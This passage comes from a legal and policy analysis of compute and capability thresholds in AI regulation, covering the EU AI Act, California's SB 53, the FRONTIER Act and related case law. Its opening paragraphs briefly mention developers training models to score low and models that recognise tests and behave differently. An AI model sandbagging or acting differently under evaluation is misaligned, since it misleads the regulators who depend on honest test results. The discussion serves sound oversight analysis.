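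Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. A model often does better with more time, better tools or instructions that suit it, so a low score may reflect a hurried test. Developers can also get low scores on purpose, by testing half-heartedly or training a model to do badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions and let the regulator's score prevail if it was clearly higher using the same method. They also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. That seems right for mathematics but not for designing viruses, a skill companies don't advertise.

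Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently than with real users. A high score on a fresh test is therefore strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks one. This makes tests more useful for bringing a model under a duty than for exempting it. A developer like Alder's, which wants to rebut the EU's presumption with poor results, should expect the Commission to ask how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities.

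### Knowing the rules in advance

The EU principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and predictable enough for people to know their obligations. American courts have a similar doctrine of fair notice. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside orders against two television networks because the FCC had not told them in advance that a single swear word or a moment of nudity could break its indecency rules.

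A compute threshold does well by this standard, since a company plans the size of its training run in advance. But the company cannot know what the finished model will be able to do, and forecasts are poor. The AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete in 80 per cent of attempts, based on how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Over a year, the first estimate implies tasks 2.8 times as long, and the second implies tasks 5.9 times as long.

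The AI Act's comparison with "the most advanced models" adds to the uncertainty, because a developer's position also depends on what its rivals release. The Commission reduces this problem by advising developers to notify it, in general, only of models above the compute threshold. EU courts also tolerate general wording in laws that apply to companies that can afford expert advice.

A regulator can make a capability threshold more predictable by publishing the test, the settings, the number of tries and the passing score. But developers can then train for the test, deliberately or not. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method and sample questions but keep the real questions secret. Outsiders have no such guidance on the classified threshold that President Trump's order of June 2026 assigned to the NSA. That may be tolerable while the scheme is voluntary, but a court should not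 accept such a threshold as the basis for a fine.

### Compute first, then tests

Koessler and colleagues would keep compute as the first filter and use capability to decide which models need stronger safeguards. Vanschoren adds that a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will do harm, and would combine general benchmarks with tests for specific dangers. He would reserve the expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

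The invented figures used earlier to compare compute thresholds illustrate what this could achieve. Of the 50 models above 10^25 operations, six were dangerous, and a seventh dangerous model was below that line. Imposing the heavy safety duty on a harmless model cost 100 million dollars, and missing a dangerous one cost 400 million. Suppose the regulator tests all 50 models, at 2 million dollars each, and imposes the heavy duty only on those the test flags. Suppose also that the test wrongly flags one harmless model in ten.

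| Scheme | Harmless models under the heavy duty | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26, no test | 6 | 3 | $1.8 billion |
| Filter at 10^25, then a test that finds 90% of dangerous models | 4.4 | 1.6 | $1.2 billion |
| Filter at 10^25, then a test that finds 50% of dangerous models | 4.4 | 4 | $2.1 billion |

The good test cuts the total cost by a third, but with the poor test the regulator would do better to rely on compute alone. The two approaches have the same total cost when the test finds about 64 per cent of the dangerous models. Nobody knows what percentage any real test finds, because nobody knows for certain which models are dangerous. Regulators could estimate it roughly by having a second team, with more time and better tools, retest some models and count the dangerous abilities the first team missed.

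The tests are better for some dangers than for others. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as fairly mature and testing for harmful manipulation as at an early stage. A regulator could therefore defend a demanding duty based on cybersecurity tests sooner than one based on manipulation tests. For manipulation, it might only require developers to report their test results.

In court, this combination would let a regulator support heavier duties with stronger evidence. The compute filter would trigger only a duty to test and report, for which a rough threshold is good enough. Heavier duties would follow from a particular model's test results, which its developer could dispute before the duties took effect. The regulator would never test a model like Birch, which is below the filter, so it would still need a power to designate individual models.

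## Changing a threshold when the evidence moves

Testing and designation classify models one at a time, so they cannot fix a threshold that the whole industry has outgrown. The industry can outgrow a threshold quickly. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, Google had just announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10^25. The threshold was a fifth of the largest known training run. The largest run in Epoch AI's latest summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. A fifth of that is 10^26, the figure Erben and colleagues recommended. Companies rarely publish their compute, so larger runs have probably taken place since. If the largest run had grown fivefold every year since Gemini, it would now be around 6 × 10^27, and a threshold at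 a fifth of it would be above 10^27.

### How many models the thresholds cover

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It put two of them, Grok-3 and (less confidently) Claude Opus 4, above 10^26. Nobody appears to have published a full count since, so any later figures are forecasts.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates spending, chip prices and the number of models released each year. Its low scenario assumes that investment stalls, and its high scenario assumes a boom. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) makes a separate forecast to the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues also predicted the number of models above 10^25, but their range is too wide to be much use as a prediction.

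| Source | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list | Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Erben and colleagues, forecast | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 | None given |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2027 | None given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | 2030 | None given | 235 (61 to 528) |

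These figures depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI's forecast counts training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share one base, are one model. It also includes only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones. For its list, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores when developers disclosed too little, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 listed models have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, and Epoch AI left off another 22 that it could not rule out.

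Growth in training compute may also slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by 2027, after which extending them further makes little economic sense. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the rate at which training compute had been growing.

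Even the low forecasts would strain a regulator. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. With 103 to 306 models above 10^25, each staff member would have about three to eight models to oversee.

A threshold defined relative to the largest training run would cover roughly the same number of new models each year. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify through 2028. But a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used. Erben and colleagues warn that this would make planning harder, and that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to move the threshold. A regulator could avoid the planning problem by publishing the threshold once a year.

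### When a sound rule goes stale

Judges in both legal systems make exceptions to the principle that a rule stands or falls on the facts at its adoption.

Congress controlled rents in Washington, D.C. during the First World War because of a housing shortage, and later extended the controls. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a law that depends on an emergency may cease to operate once the emergency ends. The Court sent the case back to find out whether the shortage still existed.

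Under the Voting Rights Act, certain states and counties, chosen partly by a numerical threshold, needed federal approval to change their election rules. The formula covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1960s or early 1970s. Congress renewed the scheme in 2006 for another 25 years and kept the old formula. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck the formula down by five votes to four, because it relied on decades-old data and "current burdens" had to be justified by "current needs".

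That judgment would not help a Californian developer much, because it relied on the equal standing of the states. Under rational-basis review, a 10^26 threshold would need only a plausible reason, and it would still have one if it covered 200 models.

Agency rules are more open to challenge when the reasons for them lapse. In 1972 the FCC adopted cable television rules as part of a compromise meant to help Congress pass a new copyright law. Congress passed the law in 1976, but the FCC refused to reconsider the rules. In *Geller v. FCC* (1979), the D.C. Circuit told the FCC to decide whether the rules still served the public interest. An agency that had justified a 10^26 threshold solely because it covered the ten or so largest models would be in a similar position once the threshold covered a hundred.

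EU judges also start by assessing a rule as of the date it was adopted. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), a German farm business challenged a rule requiring it to kill healthy cattle from the same cohort as an animal with mad cow disease. The Court of Justice upheld the rule, but added that if new information shows that milder measures would control a risk, the institutions, and the Commission in particular, should get the rules amended. The Court went further in *Schrems* (2015), which concerned a 2000 Commission decision approving transfers of personal data to the United States. It held that the Commission had to check periodically whether its finding about American data protection was still justified, and that judges reviewing the decision had to take later events into account.

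A developer contesting the 10^25 threshold could cite *Schrems*, because a finding about which models are most advanced also goes out of date. The Commission would answer that it made the data decision itself, whereas the legislators set the 10^25 threshold and created a procedure for updating it. That answer is persuasive only if somebody uses that procedure.

### The Commission's duty to amend 10^25

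Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments to consider. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they let smaller models match today's leading ones, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it because it lets more developers cross it.

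If the Commission does nothing, Article 265 TFEU allows an action for failure to act. The claimant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission doesn't define its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue.

Sweden won such a case against the European Commission in 2015. EU law had required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, arguing that it first needed an impact assessment. In *Sweden v Commission*, the General Court held that the duty was clear, precise and unconditional, and that the need for an assessment did not excuse the delay.

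Article 51(3) sets no deadline, and "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when to amend the threshold. A member state that sued today would have to show that no reasonable Commission could think 10^25 still reflected the state of the art. Epoch AI's estimates would give it some good evidence, since they put the threshold at a fiftieth of the largest known training run and below the compute used to train GPT-4, a model from early 2023. The Commission could reply that a low threshold does less harm when developers can rebut the presumption, and that improving algorithms are a reason to be cautious about raising it. The Commission would probably win for now, but its case gets weaker each year that it neither amends the threshold nor explains why not.

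A developer would have more trouble suing. Companies can complain only that an institution failed to adopt an act addressed to them or, under the case law, one that would concern them closely enough for them to challenge it. A general threshold is hard to fit into either category. If the Commission firmly refused to act, that would also end its failure to act, and the claimant would have to challenge the refusal instead. Even if the court found the inaction unlawful, the Commission would have to act but would still choose the threshold.

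Article 290 TFEU lets the Commission use a delegated act to change only "non-essential elements" of a law, within the aims and scope the legislators defined. Moving the threshold to 10^26 is well inside that power. Setting it at 10^30 would leave the presumption with no effect, which would amount to repealing part of the Act.

The same limit affects the Commission's reasons. The power exists to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which does not depend on how many officials are available to examine models. Erben and colleagues treat regulators' capacity as a legitimate reason to raise a threshold, which is sensible policy advice. In a delegated act, however, capacity would be safer as a supporting point, since a court could annul an act whose main reason lay outside the power.

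The AI Act grants this power for five years from August 2024 and renews it unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it earlier. Either can also block an individual delegated act within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

### Refusing to change and changing course

Anyone can petition a US federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. Courts can review a refusal, though very deferentially. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), environmental groups had asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate pollutants that, in its judgment, contributed to air pollution endangering public health or welfare. The EPA refused, citing scientific uncertainty, the President's voluntary programmes and the effect on negotiations with other countries.

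The Supreme Court ruled five to four against the EPA. The agency could decline to act if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it explained why it could not or would not decide whether they did. It could not rely on policy preferences unrelated to the question Congress had asked. An AI agency required by statute to determine which models were dangerous could likewise refuse to raise its threshold because tests had found dangerous abilities in models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but not because it wanted a bargaining chip in trade talks.

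The leading case on agencies changing policy is *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an earlier round of the dispute about swearing on television. The FCC had generally tolerated isolated swear words for decades, but in 2004 it decided that a single one could break the rules. Fox argued that an agency must explain a change of policy better than it would a new policy.

The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. An agency changing its policy has to show that it knows it is doing so, that the statute allows the new policy and that there are good reasons for it. It doesn't have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones, but it must explain the change in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. The FCC had no studies on how a single swear word affects children, and the Court did not expect any, because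 nobody could run the experiment. An agency changing a compute threshold could not justify missing evidence that way, because it can test the models.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the government had ended a programme for about 700,000 people brought to the United States as children. The programme protected them from deportation and made them eligible for work permits and other benefits. The department ended all of it, saying the benefits were unlawful. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the benefits, and had ignored how people had built their lives around the programme. An agency that raised a threshold because outside audits cost too much would repeat the first mistake if it also ended incident reports without considering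 whether to keep them.

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously found that the Food and Drug Administration's refusals to approve flavoured e-cigarette liquids were consistent enough with its earlier guidance not to count as a change. The agency had refused because the makers had not shown, with strong studies, that the flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. A federal appeals court had agreed with the makers that the guidance led them to expect a lower standard. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside because the agency had stressed rigorous evidence in the guidance and had never promised to accept anything less. An AI agency that says early on that it may replace its tests or counting methods will find it easier to do so later.

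### California's yearly review

The California Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on SB 53 are meant to keep the term "frontier model" attached to models at the frontier. The law tells the department to consider five things:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. The department must match a federal definition where that fits the purposes of California's law.
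2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them.
4. How simple it is to decide whether the law covers a model or company.
5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three factors favour a compute threshold over a capability threshold, because nobody knows whether a model meets a capability threshold until it exists. None of the five factors covers how dangerous the models near the threshold are, or how many there are. The department can still consider both, because it must also assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes. If it looks only at the five factors, it will probably conclude that 10^26 works well, even if that number no longer marks the frontier.

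Evidence about frontier models could lead the department to recommend either raising or lowering the threshold. The forecasts of model counts suggest raising it, while the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary that otherwise praises SB 53, warns that a static 10^26 will eventually miss powerful models. The department would have to choose whether the threshold should identify each year's largest models or track a fixed level of ability.

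The department collected comments through an online form until 1 June 2026 and said it might publish all of them with the commenters' names. By early December it did not appear to have published the comments or a report, and the State of California lists only a due date for the first report, 1 January 2027.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given this work more legal weight. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold by regulation, and developers could have challenged that regulation as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. SB 53 leaves the decision to legislators. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) on the working group's draft report had warned that state agencies might lack the capacity or knowledge to update definitions well. It suggested predictable reviews, set procedures and a competent body with enough resources. SB 53 provides for predictable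 reviews, but the department can only advise.

### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise thresholds by regulation after public comment, a power California withheld. This would apply to the compute threshold of 10^26 and to the revenue and spending thresholds. Each threshold would have to be the one "best calculated" to include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest. The Under Secretary would have to consider algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of building models, inflation and the effect on the companies concerned. Changes would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

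At least every two years, the Under Secretary would also have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the decision and the reasons for it. This duty is more definite than the one in Article 51(3), which applies "when necessary". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to take a specific step that the law requires. A court could therefore order the Under Secretary to carry out a missed review, but could not require a particular result.

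The bill lets the Under Secretary raise a threshold but not lower it. Evidence that dangerous abilities now appear in models below 10^26 could justify keeping that number, but only Congress could lower it. The Under Secretary would have to consider algorithmic efficiency when deciding whether to raise a threshold, even though it is mostly a reason to lower one.

The Under Secretary might also be unable to reverse an increase, because returning the threshold from 10^27 to 10^26 would be a decrease. Government lawyers could argue that the power to raise a threshold includes the power to repeal an increase. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide this without deferring to their interpretation.

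Raising the threshold would free the models that fall below it from emergency orders as well as a reporting duty. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, explains that the Commerce Secretary could issue these orders to restrict a "frontier model" that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer count as a frontier model. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this field, so California might be unable to step in.

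One reason for the one-way design is that it protects small companies from a regulator that keeps widening its reach. This matches the sponsors' aim. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin describes the target as "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Erben and colleagues would also lower a threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would cover many older models. But they assume that a regulator can designate individual models, which the bill does not allow.

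### From 10^26 to 10^27

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as drafted. The Under Secretary has reviewed the compute threshold once and kept it, finding that models above 10^26 generally presented a catastrophic risk. Two years later, the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27. The figures that follow are invented.

A hurried explanation might contain five sentences.

| Explanation that would fail | Legal question it tries to answer | What is wrong |
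|---|---|---|
| "We are raising the compute threshold to 10^27 operations under section 3(f)." | Does the agency have the power? | Nothing; the Act allows increases. |
| "AI has advanced rapidly, and 10^26 is out of date." | Are there good reasons for the change? | It does not say what 10^26 no longer does, or mention the earlier finding that these models were dangerous. |
| "The new threshold will focus oversight on the most advanced models and support innovation." | Does the number serve the statute's aim? | The Act asks which models present catastrophic risk. |
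| "We considered alternatives and all comments." | Did the agency deal with alternatives and objections? | It names none and answers none. |
| "We will keep the threshold under review." | Did the agency deal with future changes? | The Act already requires reviews, and they cannot bring the number down again. |

A better explanation could still fit on a page. In a hypothetical one, the Under Secretary reports having counted 150 models above 10^26 operations, 40 of them above 10^27.

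| Explanation that would probably survive | Legal question it answers |
|---|---|
| "We are raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations under section 3(f), which lets us increase it but not lower it." | Does the agency have the power? |
| "Two years ago we found that models above 10^26 generally presented a catastrophic risk, and we no longer think so." | Does the agency know that it is changing position? (*Fox*) |
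| "At that time we had no test results for models just above 10^26, and we have since tested all 150 models above it." | Why does it depart from its earlier finding? (*Fox*) |
| "Of the 40 models above 10^27, 18 reached the level of ability at which we consider a catastrophe foreseeable, compared with 2 of the 110 below it." | Does the evidence support the choice, on the question Congress asked? (*State Farm*) |
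| "Those two models can find certain software flaws, but the owners of nearly all affected systems have since repaired them." | Did it deal with evidence against the change? |
| "A threshold of 3 × 10^26 would have kept 50 more models in the category, none of which reached the level, and would still have missed these two." | Why not a smaller increase? |
| "Industry groups asked for 3 × 10^27, but that would have released five of the 18 models that did reach the level." | Why not a larger one? |
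| "We considered raising the revenue and spending thresholds instead, but those apply to whole companies and would have eased the duties on their largest models too." | Did it consider options already in the statute? (*Regents*) |
| "Commenters warned that better methods will bring dangerous abilities below 10^27; we expect this for up to six models in two years, and will repeat the tests after one." | Did it answer the main objection? (*Ohio*) |
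| "Insurers told us that they use the published reports on these 110 models, so existing reports will remain public." | Did it consider who relies on the old rule? (*Fox*, *Regents*) |
| "The change will save developers about 330 million dollars a year, which we think outweighs the loss of future reports on models that rarely pose a serious risk." | Did it weigh the effects the statute mentions? |

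This explanation is strong mostly because of its fourth sentence. The two shares, 45 per cent and about 2 per cent, are so far apart that a court would not need to understand the tests in detail. If they had been 45 and 30 per cent, the rule would have failed however carefully it was drafted.

An opponent would attack the tests first, because the rule relies on low scores. The Under Secretary should therefore put in the record how hard the testers tried, and what a second team found when it retested some of the 110 models. The sentence about repaired software is the next weakest, because "nearly all" needs a source. Commenters should be able to respond to that source before the rule is final.

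The opponent would also need standing, meaning an injury that a court recognises. The developers of the 110 models gain from the change, so they have no reason to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a group cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose a policy. A safety organisation could argue that the rule deprives it of reports the Act required companies to publish. The Court accepted a similar argument from voters in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). A developer just above 10^27 could complain that the agency had exempted its competitors. So a badly explained increase is less likely to be challenged in court than a badly explained decrease, although the increase might be the more dangerous mistake.

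### The same change in an EU delegated act

If the Commission raised its own threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, it would have to answer a different main question. Because the AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, the Commission would not have to show that the models it released from the presumption were safe, only that they had fallen behind. The core of its reasons could be short, again with invented figures for the tests:

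"When the legislators set the threshold, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest now known used about 5 × 10^26. Of 60 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, 57 scored well below the most advanced models on the Commission's tests. The Commission will consider designating the other three."

The last sentence would replace several in the American version. The Commission can bring an individual model back into scope, so it can accept a few misses more easily than the Under Secretary could. It can also lower the threshold later, so the increase is less final.

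The Commission would consult experts from the member states and normally publish a draft for feedback, but it would have no duty to answer every serious comment. The Parliament or the Council could then veto the act for political reasons, however good its evidence. The detailed test results could stay in a separate document, provided the Commission had them before it adopted the act.

The likely claimants would also differ. A member state that thought the increase reckless could sue without showing any injury, and could use the precautionary argument that Sweden made about paraquat. The Commission should therefore add a sentence on the risks of the 57 models, even though Article 51(3) does not require one. It should also state when the existing duties of the 57 developers end, since the Act has no express rule for a model that leaves the category because the threshold moved.
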